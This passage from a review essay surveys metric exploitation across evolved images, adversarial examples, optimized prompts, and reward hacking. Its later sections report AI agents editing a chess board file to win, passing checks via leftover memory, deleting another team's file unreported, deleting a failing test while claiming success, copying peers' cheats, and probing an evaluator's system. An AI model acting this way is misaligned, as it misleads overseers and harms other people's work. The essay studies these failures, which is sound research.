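*f* = 1 − (average *d*)²

where *c* is a feature of the candidate and *t* the same feature of the target. A run succeeded if *f* exceeded 0.75. The paper equates this with an average error of 5.75%, a figure that fits the formula only if one leaves out the square. With the square, an image that was off by nearly 14% everywhere would pass, so the bar was not high.

| Target | Successes in 20 runs | Generations (original) | Functions (original) | Connections (original) |
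|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 14 | 3,774 (1) | 19.5 (6) | 23.4 (5) |
| Crescent | 11 | 3,500 (12) | 20.3 (7) | 26.4 (7) |
| Eye | 1 | 4,840 (12) | 18 (10) | 24 (16) |
| Warp | 0 | none (5) | none (9) | none (12) |
| Butterfly | 0 | none (90) | none (25) | none (75) |
| Skull | 0 | none (74) | none (23) | none (57) |

The figures outside the brackets are averages over the successful runs. The search failed on the harder pictures and took hundreds or thousands of times longer on the easy ones. The software could draw the targets, since it had drawn them before. Woolley and Stanley attribute the results to searching for a set target. A score for resemblance rewards only images that already look like the goal, and the skull's ancestors did not look like a skull. A more accurate measure of resemblance would have given the crescent and the dish even lower scores. Such a score also favours small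 local repairs, and Woolley and Stanley argue that these accumulated and made the successful networks two to four times larger than the originals.

The evidence on network size is weaker than the evidence on failure. The paper illustrates ten runs for each target, and the final networks had 12 to 27 functions and 15 to 34 connections, whatever the target. For the butterfly and the skull, that is far fewer connections than the originals had. The successful networks also had thousands of generations in which to add parts, while the original crescent had only 12 generations. Their extra size may be due as much to the length of the search as to the effect of a target on how a network is built.

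Later experiments suggest that a search can succeed with a target if it also keeps a variety of solutions. Novelty search, which Lehman and Stanley (2011) describe in *Abandoning Objectives*, ignores the goal and rewards any behaviour unlike what the search has already found. In mazes where the path to the exit first leads away from it, novelty search succeeded more often than a search that rewarded closeness to the exit. MAP-Elites is a compromise that keeps varied solutions but still scores each one. In *Are quality diversity algorithms better at generating stepping stones than objective-based search?*, Gaier, Asteroth and Mouret (2019) returned to the problem of matching user-bred images and found that this type of search did far better than selecting by score alone.

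The score and the method of adjusting weights also matter. In *Towards Stepping Stones in Goal-Directed Search*, Dean and Cheney set NEAT to match five images, four of them from Picbreeder. NEAT produced simple, blurry shapes when they scored candidates by pixel error. They then compared images by the features a trained vision network extracts, and plain NEAT reached a similarity of 0.44. Tuning each network's weights by gradient descent raised this to 0.62, and also supplying extra wave patterns as inputs raised it to 0.71. The 2011 result therefore shows that one score and one search method failed, but it doesn't establish that targets make good pictures unreachable.

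### The same picture from a different network

Gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks, can copy the skull exactly. It adjusts all the weights a little at a time in whichever direction reduces the error. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) rearranged the Picbreeder skull network into ordinary layers, replaced its weights with random ones and trained it to reproduce the picture. They then compared the insides of the two networks, which is unusually easy with CPPNs because each node's activity can be drawn as a picture.

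In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate nodes correspond to the eyes, the nose and the mouth. The trained copy's layers are a patchwork, and the two halves match only at the final output. When the researchers varied one weight at a time in the original, some weights opened the mouth or closed an eye while the image remained a skull. In the copy, every weight they varied produced meaningless distortion. They call the copy's disorder a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because the network handles one regularity in several unconnected places, and entangled because features that ought to be independent affect one another.

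Both networks score perfectly, so the score cannot distinguish them. Many arrangements of weights draw the same skull, but few are orderly, so a search that tests only the picture will probably find a disorderly one. The abundance of disorderly arrangements resembles that of long programs in genetic programming. Picbreeder tested the arrangement indirectly, because users were unlikely to continue with a picture if its offspring were all distorted and left them nothing to choose from. *On the benefits of divergent search for evolved representations* argues more generally that a solution's current fitness does not reflect its potential for later change.

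Kumar and colleagues suspect that large language models have the same flaw, but their evidence for this is much thinner. They report that GPT-3 (2020) could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese. This is consistent with two separate mechanisms for addition. However, inconsistent answers can have many causes, and GPT-4 no longer made the mistake. They present the hypothesis as a position to be debated. They also list other possible explanations for the orderly skull, including the order in which its features appeared, NEAT's use of small starting networks, and the copy's training on only one image.

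Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested one such rival explanation, the network's wiring. They kept the sparse connections of a Picbreeder network, randomised its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. The trained network had partly symmetrical internal features. They also developed a method that repeatedly removes duplicate nodes and retrains the rest. They altered each weight in turn and had a vision-language model judge whether the picture still showed the same object. With the best training method, the share of weights that passed was 0.18 for the skull, 0.28 for a butterfly and 0.24 for an apple. Networks pruned of the same number of weights by three standard methods scored zero, while the Picbreeder originals scored 0.63, 0.86 and 0.57. Wiring thus explains part of the difference, and gradient descent does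 not always produce complete disorder.

In *Are UFOs Real?*, a reply that shares two authors with the original paper, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network to compress the first one's internal activity, and rewarded the first both for drawing the butterfly and for being easy to compress. The first network's internal patterns became visibly more regular. On a separate problem, division modulo 97, the same technique let a network find the general rule in about a twelfth of the usual training steps. Kumar and colleagues had hinted that orderly networks might require an open-ended search like Picbreeder's, but these results suggest that adding a term to the score may be enough.

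There is also some evidence that the order is useful. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly trained networks to change one part of a picture and then change it back, and checked the damage to the rest. Picbreeder networks lost much less than trained copies. The advantage applied to changes that suited the Picbreeder networks' organisation, and Lehman and Stanley expect unsuitable changes to break them too. But fresh networks also forgot less after learning to imitate the orderly internal features, which suggests that the organisation is the cause.

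### Selector, goal and discards

Picbreeder differed from the classifier experiment in who selected the images, what they selected for, and how many candidates they discarded. Earle and colleagues changed the selector by rebuilding the site and having a vision-language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, choose the parents, with no instruction about what to breed. Each run had 2,000 sessions of 20 generations. One of their measures, semantic recall, uses software that matches images to words to judge how close the published pictures come to 1,824 common objects. Human users scored 0.089, the model 0.087 and random choice 0.080. On visual variety, the model scored 0.614, hardly better than random choice at 0.612, while people scored 0.681. The model often published dozens of near-copies of the same fox or fishbone.

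When the researchers gave the model 1,000 different personalities to increase variety, its score for variety of meaning rose to 0.734, just above the 0.730 for humans. But nonsense also returned, with 10 to 20% of the pictures now busy, uninterpretable patterns of a kind almost absent from the other runs. Gemini 2.5 Pro both bred the pictures and wrote the captions used to calculate the variety score. Earle and colleagues compare these patterns to images designed to fool a classifier.

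In a Picbreeder session of about 20 generations, a user looked at about 300 images for each one published, or nearly three million for the recorded collection. The runs that selected images at random discarded candidates at a similar rate and produced the least recognisable pictures, so discarding helps only if the selector can tell what is worth keeping. The skull's line of descent involved only about 1,100 images over 74 generations, while each failed attempt to re-evolve it went through 4.5 million.

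The effect of the goal is harder to isolate. Nguyen and colleagues pursued up to 1,000 goals at once and let images switch between them, much as Picbreeder's users changed their minds, but their archive still filled with unrecognisable images. Gaier and colleagues used the same type of search with a real picture as the target, and it worked well. Keeping a variety of candidates evidently helps a search find high-scoring images, but if stripes score highly as a starfish, the search will produce stripes. Human choice made recognisability part of the test, so the contrast supports the conclusion that a search produces recognisable images when its selector can tell them from nonsense, but not the broader claim that metrics ruin pictures.

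Picbreeder's users also had the advantage of naming a picture after they had bred it. Any recognisable object counted as a success, whereas images bred for the classifier had to match labels fixed in advance. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that NEAT has produced the skull only once, and report that visitors who came to the site wanting a particular picture were often frustrated.

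## Adversarial examples: whether nonsense to people is noise to the model

AlexNet's confidence that a pattern of orange on blue is a starfish may come from a fault specific to that network. Alternatively, the pattern may contain a feature that helps distinguish starfish from other objects but that people overlook. In that case, the pattern is not noise to the model, even though people can't make sense of it. Researchers have used adversarial examples to test this distinction.

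An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered, usually by very little, so that a model gets it wrong. A person still sees a dog, but the classifier switches from "dog" to "frog", often with high confidence. The standard methods calculate which changes will raise the wrong label's score, so blind variation can't be the cause of any nonsense they produce.

### Many small changes that add up

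Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the problem to simple addition. A linear classifier multiplies each number in the input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker may change each number by at most ε. The score rises most if every change has the same sign as its weight, and the total rise is then

ε × *m* × *n*

where *m* is the average size of the weights and *n* is the number of inputs.

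A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01 and ε is 0.007, roughly the smallest step an 8-bit image can record on the scale used in the paper. If every number changes by ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,528, or about 10.5. If a logistic function converts the score into a probability, that is enough to raise a label's probability from 0.7% to 99.6%. Changes of the same size with random signs would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by about 0.03.

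Goodfellow and colleagues tested a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. They shifted every pixel by a quarter of the range from black to white, making it lighter or darker depending on the sign of its weight. People could still read the digits, but the classifier's error rate rose to 99%. The pattern they had added looked unrelated to 3s or 7s.

The same recipe works on neural networks if the attacker replaces the weights with the gradient, which gives the effect of each pixel on the network's error. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested networks made up of many linear pieces and found that the path from an image to its adversarial version crossed many of them, and tended to cross more than a path in a random direction did. This contradicts the explanation's main assumption, that a small change stays within one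 piece. The sum above is exact for linear classifiers but only partly explains adversarial examples in deep networks. It also doesn't show whether the weights that the attacker follows correspond to anything real in the pictures.

### Training on labels that look wrong

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that patterns that look like nonsense to people often help a model classify images correctly. The paper defines a feature *f* as any function that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For two classes labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1, a feature is useful when the average of *y* × *f*(*x*) is above zero. It is robust when that average stays above zero even after an attacker makes the most damaging permitted change to every image.

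Suppose the permitted changes can lower *y* × *f*(*x*) by 0.5. A feature with an average of 0.8 drops to 0.3 and is robust. A feature with an average of 0.3 helps classify ordinary images, but under attack its average drops to −0.2 and it points to the wrong class. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so the classifier will use both features. Ilyas and colleagues write that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive feature.

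To test whether photographs contain useful features that are not robust, researchers started with CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. For each training image, they picked a target class, altered the image slightly until an ordinary classifier assigned it to that class, and changed the label to match. To a person, the results look like normal photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers then trained a new classifier on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They repeated the experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

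| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random target class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, fixed target for each class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed-target version is the harder test because it gives every image of one class the same wrong label. All dogs might be labeled as frogs, for example. A network that learned what dogs look like would then classify every dog in the test as a frog and score close to zero. The network scored 43.7%, so it must have relied heavily on the small alterations, even though the visible shapes also predicted the training labels.

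The researchers also made a training set that kept mainly the features used by a classifier resistant to attack. Ordinary training on this set produced a classifier that was fairly resistant as well. Since the training method had not changed, some of the vulnerability must come from the data.

People may partly perceive these patterns. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes experiments with two kinds of adversarial image in which people agreed with the machine's labels at rates well above chance. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that the features respond to small patterns that usually occur mixed in with larger, readable ones.

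### Replies to the experiment

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) summarizes the six comments that the journal *Distill* published on the original paper. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first but independently reproduced the main result.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) offers a partial alternative explanation for the random-target result. Pushing an image towards "frog" may add a faint trace of something people could in principle see, such as a greener tint, and a new network could learn from that. Goh calculates that such traces account for at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy. He found no evidence that they contributed to the fixed-target result, where the visible features strongly indicate the wrong class.

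In *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, Wallace (2019) questioned whether the alterations were needed. He briefly trained a network on CIFAR-10, had it label the training images, and kept only the 18,768 it got wrong. A new network trained on these unaltered images with their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. He also trained a network on handwritten digits and had it label pictures of clothing, so a dress might be labelled an 8. A second network trained only on the clothing and these labels classified 91% of real digits correctly. Wallace concludes that the wrong labels leak information about the network that produced them, and that the new network partly copies the original one.

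*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) provides the best check on that idea. Nakkiran trained ten extra networks and altered each image to fool the original network while the extra ten still tended to classify it correctly. These images fooled the original network 99.3% of the time but a newly trained network only 1.7% of the time, whereas images made by the standard method fooled a new network 82.5% of the time. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-target experiment with both kinds of images. The classifier trained on standard alterations got 33.2% of ordinary test images right. The one trained on Nakkiran's alterations got 2.8% right and gave 70.8% the shifted label, so it had learned the visible shapes and nothing from the alterations. These labels also came from a trained network's mistakes, so the classifier should have done better if leaked labels were enough.

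Nakkiran also showed that adversarial examples can arise from a fault in the network, without any hidden features in the data. He trained a network to tell black squares from white ones, with a little noise in the pixels and a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple rule can solve this task and withstand changes of 0.9 to every pixel. But his network had memorized the wrong labels, and a change of 0.01 reversed almost all its answers.

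Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree that some adversarial examples are just bugs, but claim that others are not, so removing the bugs would not remove the vulnerability. The exchange also produced a practical test for unreadable patterns. A pattern that affects only the network it was made for is probably exploiting a quirk of that network, while one that also affects separately trained networks, and that a new network can learn from, probably carries information. By this test, the evolved fooling images were a mixture of the two.

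### Changing the metric

If a classifier's score rewards patterns that people can't see, one remedy is to train the classifier to ignore them. Adversarial training looks for the most damaging small change to each training image and trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. When Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on handwritten digits, the error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

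The linear case shows why adversarial training should favour visible patterns. An attacker can move the score by at most ε times the sum of the sizes of all the weights. For 150,528 weights of 0.01, that limit was about 10.5. For a classifier with weights of 0.1 on 1,000 inputs and zero on the rest, it would be only 0.7. Adversarial training therefore discourages the classifier from relying on faint patterns spread over the whole picture, so raising the score requires larger changes.

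Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used a robust classifier to make pictures. They started each picture from a random image with the typical colours and layout of its class, then repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise the class score, within a limit on the total change. The randomly chosen samples they displayed were recognizable animals and objects. Nguyen and colleagues had raised the score of an ordinary classifier in much the same way and got mostly unrecognizable images. The starting images helped Santurkar and colleagues somewhat, but their method also turned rough sketches of animals into realistic pictures.

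The classifier was only 45% accurate on ImageNet, which is poor by the usual measure, but it worked much better for guiding image generation.

Two automatic measures of picture quality gave conflicting results. On the Inception Score, which is higher for images that another classifier labels confidently, the pictures scored 259, ahead of 233 for BigGAN, the leading image generator at the time. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares generated images with real ones and where lower is better, they scored 36.0 to BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are essentially adversarial examples, which tend to raise the confidence of other classifiers too. The effect they were trying to avoid could therefore have inflated the Inception Score.

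Adversarial training also can't supply knowledge the classifier never needed. If a classifier learns to tell two kinds of animal apart by their surroundings, raising its score changes the surroundings. This happened with some of the researchers' classifiers for horses and zebras.

### Changing how the search moves

Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, kept an ordinary metric and changed how the search adjusts the picture. They used CLIP, a family of models that score how well an image matches a text. Adjusting individual pixels to raise the CLIP score produces an image that scores as a near-perfect match but looks like noise. Fort and Whitaker instead built each picture as a sum of layers, from a single block of colour to a full 224-by-224-pixel grid, and adjusted all the layers together. A change to a coarse layer shifts many pixels at once, so large shapes form easily.

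After 100 steps this produced recognizable volcanoes, city skylines and flags. The method made the search much less likely to end at a noisy solution, but did not rule such solutions out, because the finest layer alone could represent any picture, including noise.

The method also changed the metric, so this result does not isolate the effect of the search. At each step, it averaged the score over three CLIP models and 32 copies of the picture with random shifts and added noise. Without the layers, this averaging gave the picture some structure but left it incoherent. Fort and Whitaker report that neither the layers nor the altered copies are enough alone. This is consistent with the evolved fooling images, which a regular encoding alone did not make recognizable.

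The search also produced pictures with writing in them, because CLIP gives a high score to a picture that contains the words of the description. To prevent this, Fort and Whitaker subtracted points for resemblance to the phrase "Optical Character Recognition". They judged quality mostly by eye, and they report that it varied from run to run and that some CLIP models worked badly for no obvious reason. Even so, the experiment shows that an ordinary model can give high scores to sensible pictures as well as to noise, and that the search method affects which it produces.

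Making models larger had not solved the problem by early 2025. Fort and Whitaker cite adversarial images from 2024 that fooled GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, and say that no defence yet worked at scale. There is less direct evidence about the models of 2026. The uninterpretable patterns that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes bred in the rebuilt Picbreeder may be a sign of the same problem, but that experiment was not designed to fool the model.

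### Prompts that only a model can use

The same question arises with text. A prompt is the text that tells a language model what to do, and a program can search for the wording that gives the best results. *RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) did this with reinforcement learning. A small network proposed prompts of two or five tokens (words or pieces of words), and a separate language model used them on a task. The reward depended on the model's results, not on whether the prompt made sense.

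The best prompts were often gibberish. One for rewriting reviews in a different tone was "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Another, "imentariesariesaryary", let the model RoBERTa-large sort news stories by topic with 80% accuracy. Across seven classification tasks, the five-token prompts averaged 75.8% accuracy, compared with 68.6% for prompts written by people. Some tokens were meaningful, such as "absolutely" in prompts for judging opinions and "News" in prompts for sorting news.

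These prompts pass part of the test for carrying information. They kept much of their effect when Deng and colleagues moved them between models, including between RoBERTa, which fills in missing words, and GPT-2, which continues a text. Prompts from small models often worked as well or better on large ones, though prompts from large models transferred less well to small ones. Prompts made of random tokens were much less effective. On the review task, GPT-2's largest version had a joint score for content, tone and fluency of 34.7 with random prompts, 53.4 with human ones and 61.4 with the optimized ones.

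Deng and colleagues then forced the search to produce more natural prompts by allowing only the 20 tokens that GPT-2 rated most likely at each position, which gave prompts such as "I love my life (". The prompts' perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under a language model, fell from about 254,000 to 82. But the score for preserving the content of the review also fell, from 72.1 to 52.4, perhaps because five tokens leave little room for a proper instruction. This resembles crowding out, although it could also mean that these models simply respond to some odd combinations of words.

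*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) instead had a language model write the changes. The model reads a record of the current prompt's results, including any error messages, and proposes a revision. The system keeps a revision if it scores better on a small batch of tasks. It then builds on any prompt that is the best so far on at least one task, which preserves some variety.

The resulting prompts are long but readable. One began as a single line asking for a search query and grew into a page of advice, such as to look for the album if the first search finds a song and the question is about its album. The method raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average score on six benchmarks from 53.0 to 65.2. Prompts developed on a smaller model, Qwen3 8B, and used unchanged on GPT-4.1 Mini also raised its average by 9 points.

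RLPrompt and GEPA differ in the age and size of their models, the length of their prompts and their tasks, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of what proposes the changes. Another experiment by Agrawal and colleagues isolates it better. They reversed the score to search for additions, such as trivia, that would make GPT-5 Mini fail at competition mathematics. The winning prompt, still in ordinary English, kept the original instructions and added that honey never spoils, that the Nile is the longest river and that dolphins sleep with one eye open. Since the reversed score didn't reward good writing, the readability most likely came from the model that wrote the edits.

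The added sentences were legible but had no purpose beyond the score. With them, GPT-5 Mini's accuracy fell from 76% to 10% on 30 problems with five attempts each. Most of its responses ended with the words "final answer" in angle brackets, copied from the formatting instruction, instead of a number. Much of the drop therefore came from a misread formatting rule, so the experiment doesn't show that trivia made the model worse at mathematics.

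## Game agents, simulated creatures and coding agents that exploit the score

The trivia about honey and dolphins was good English that served only to change a score. Agents in games, physics simulators and computer systems often behave in a similarly orderly but pointless way. For example, a boat circles a lagoon to collect points, or a program passes a sorting test by returning an empty list. An observer can easily follow either behavior. Most of these cases are metric exploitation, and in many of them researchers could identify the exact gap in the metric and close it, although the fix sometimes opened another.

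### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent that the company trained by reinforcement learning to play CoastRunners, a video game in which players race motorboats along a course. The agent's reward was the game's score. Players earn points by hitting targets along the route, and the game gives none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a high score would reflect a good race, so it had included the game in an internal benchmark for racing.

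The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track. It still scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than anyone could by completing the course normally.

DeepMind (2020) treats the points for targets as a shaping reward, which pays an agent for intermediate steps so that it learns faster. Shaping rewards can change which strategy is best unless they are "potential-based". Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell worked out that condition in 1999. A potential-based reward for a single move has the form

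*F* = γ × Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*)

where Φ gives every situation a number, *s* and *s*′ are the situations before and after the move, and γ discounts later rewards. Take γ = 1 and let Φ be the percentage of the course that the boat has completed. A boat that advances from 20% to 30% earns 10 points, and it loses them if it goes back, so a full circle earns nothing. In the lagoon, every circle earned the value of three targets. The designer would still have to add a separate reward for finishing, because shaping of this kind only helps the agent find a goal that the main reward already contains.

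Clark and Amodei proposed other fixes. An agent could learn by imitating human players, most of whom try to finish. People could also rate the agent's attempts, and Clark and Amodei thought that very little feedback might have been enough to stop the circling. Or the agent could learn from many racing games that finishing usually matters. They reported no results for these methods on the boat game, and they warned that a neural network that infers a reward from other games might have adversarial examples.

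The loop is pointless only if the purpose of the game is to win races. A player who cared only about the high-score table would have good reason to copy the loop.

### Creatures that fell over

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Joel Lehman and many colleagues, collects first-hand accounts from researchers who run evolutionary algorithms and simulate living things. In one account, Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures in 1994 from jointed blocks, with small neural networks to move the joints. He wanted them to walk or crawl, and the metric was their average speed over the ground during ten simulated seconds. The creatures became tall and rigid and fell over instead of growing useful limbs, and some added a somersault to travel further.

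Selection kept making the creatures taller because taller ones scored more by falling over. In an invented example, a rigid tower 10 metres high topples about its foot and its middle moves 5 metres sideways, which averages half a metre per second over ten seconds. A tower twice as high scores twice as much. Each small increase in height therefore raised fitness a little, whereas a first, clumsy leg might not have raised it at all. The metric counted motion from energy the creature had at the start, so Sims gave each creature time to fall and settle before the measurement began.

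Peter Krčah bred similar creatures to jump. He began by scoring the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures did well by being tall towers that stood still. He first tried to fix this by scoring how high the block that started closest to the ground rose. Some scores went up nearly tenfold, but those creatures were not jumping. They had a heavy head on a long thin pole, and they kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, so that the foot swung high into the air.

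GenProg repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to them. In one evaluation, it received a buggy sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contains nothing out of order. Testing that the output has the same items as the input would reject this change.

These accounts show that blind variation is enough to find an exploit, but they can't show how common exploits are. Researchers contributed the accounts for being surprising, and the collection includes no count of the runs in which the creatures learned to walk as intended.

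Closing gaps one at a time may also never remove them all. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* mentions another evolved design, a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers instead of generating its own. The paper calls a proxy reward unhackable if no change in behaviour that raises the proxy ever lowers the true reward. Across all policies that choose actions with some set of probabilities, two rewards that don't rank every policy identically can be unhackable only if one of them is constant and so gives the agent nothing to learn from. This is because the probabilities can shift by tiny amounts in any direction, and wherever the two rewards disagree about a trade-off, some shift raises one and lowers the other.

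However, if the set of policies is finite, useful unhackable pairs always exist. For instance, if the boat could only have finished quickly or slowly, a score that favoured the quick finish would have been safe. The theorem also proves only that a harmful change exists, and a given search may never find it.

### Searches that use language models

Evolutionary searches in which language models propose the changes also find gaps in their metrics. In February 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which evolved faster versions of CUDA kernels, the small programs that carry out calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. Kernels that gave correct answers were scored on their speed relative to standard code. Sakana reported that many ran 10 to 100 times as fast as that code.

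Outside programmers checked the published code within a day or so. One kernel with a listed speedup of about 150 times was actually about three times slower than the standard version. It had apparently passed the correctness check by returning memory in which the evaluation code had left the right answer. Sakana acknowledged that its system had found such a flaw in the evaluation code, and said it would strengthen the checks and revise its results. The flaw accounted for only part of the reported gains, but nobody could tell which part from the scores alone.

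Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner (2025) met the same difficulty in *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, in which they applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. AlphaEvolve sometimes exploited loopholes in the verifier, the program that checks and scores a proposed solution. One loophole arose when a problem required a function to be positive everywhere but the verifier checked it only at certain points. Suppose a verifier requires that a function never be negative and tests it at every multiple of 0.1. The function

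*f*(*x*) = −sin²(10π*x*)

is zero at each of those points and passes, although it drops to −1 halfway between them. A finer grid only moves the problem, because a function can oscillate faster. A sounder repair is to calculate a guaranteed bound on the function between the points. Another loophole arose when a cheap and unreliable language model did some of the checking. With better verifiers the same system matched the best known solution to most of the problems and improved on several, so the exploits don't count against the search method as such.

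In a test by Palisade Research, models cheated at chess without any loop of variation and selection running during the game. Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, recounts how Palisade told the models to win against Stockfish, an engine they could not beat. OpenAI's o3 won no games fairly but hacked its environment in 88% of its runs, for example by editing the file that stored the board. The earlier o1-preview attempted a hack in 36% of 123 runs. The metric was a win, and the model could exploit it because it could write to the file that recorded the position. Keeping that file out of its reach would close this gap. Any trial and error that shaped this behaviour happened earlier, in training, and the model could then work out a new exploit from a description of the task.

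### How often current agents cheat

The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, which covers 20 models. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) adds that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times.

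| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

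The confidence intervals are wide. Claude Opus 5.5's runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little, but no plausible error would put it near the bottom of the table. Gray Swan also defines cheating more broadly than metric exploitation, covering tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting it. This did free space, but a measure of free space doesn't reflect whose work was deleted.

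Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skill by asking a model to find a hidden string of characters without leaving the permitted area. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested tried to cheat some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating as 14.1%. Some models searched the internet for solutions, and others attacked the machine they were running on. When a configuration error made one task impossible, a model ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation system.

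All such rates depend on how well evaluators can detect cheating. AISI used a language model to read the records and regards its figures as a lower bound. Asking the agents could not replace this check, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, warns that both human inspectors and model judges can be unreliable, and instead plants known loopholes in the tasks so that software can detect when an agent uses one. This gives a firm count for the planted loopholes but provides less information about other exploits.

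Serious cases look rarer outside the laboratory. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents severely misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. This figure isn't comparable with Gray Swan's, since most real sessions may offer little opportunity to cheat. One agent, which had to convert a set of tests to a new system, deleted a failing test and then announced with a tick mark that it had converted them all. Its well-organised summary made the omission harder to notice.

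Cheats can also spread when agents copy each other. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six models and about 20,000 agents. When agents knew that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Among those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. An evolutionary algorithm normally removes rejected variants, but here they stayed visible and agents kept building on them. On a new problem with an empty record, the cheating rate was 70% among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat and 32% among those that had seen nothing.

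### Why some strategies spread during training

A trait can become more common in training even if the reward never mentions it. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970 to describe biological evolution, says by how much. When copying is faithful, it reduces to

change in average *z* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / average *w*

where *z* is the trait, *w* is the reward and Cov is their covariance, a measure of how far they rise and fall together. Suppose half of a model's attempts at a task begin with a numbered plan. Attempts with a plan pass 60% of the time and the others 40%, so the average reward is 0.5 and the covariance is 0.05. If the next round draws on attempts in proportion to their reward, the share with plans rises by 0.05 / 0.5, from 50% to 60%. The sum comes out the same whether the plans helped or merely accompanied good work, which is how hitchhiking happens. Poli and McPhee's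 equation for program size has the same logic, with length as the trait.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tested this on a very small artificial policy. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and the experimenters varied a second trait's correlation with that quality. The trait rose when the correlation was positive and fell when it was negative, closely following the equation. A trait could not spread if none of the actions displayed it.

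Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, which is reasoning about what would earn a high reward and acting on it. The CoastRunners boat hacked its reward without being a reward-seeker, because it had no concept of a reward. A model that avoids tampering with a test only because it expects a grader to catch it is a reward-seeker, even though it doesn't hack in that case.

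Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It predicts that with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. If 1,000 rounds of training are split evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them, such as circling a lagoon, can be reinforced at most 100 times. With 100 environments, the maximum falls to 10. A strategy that works everywhere can be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds in both cases.

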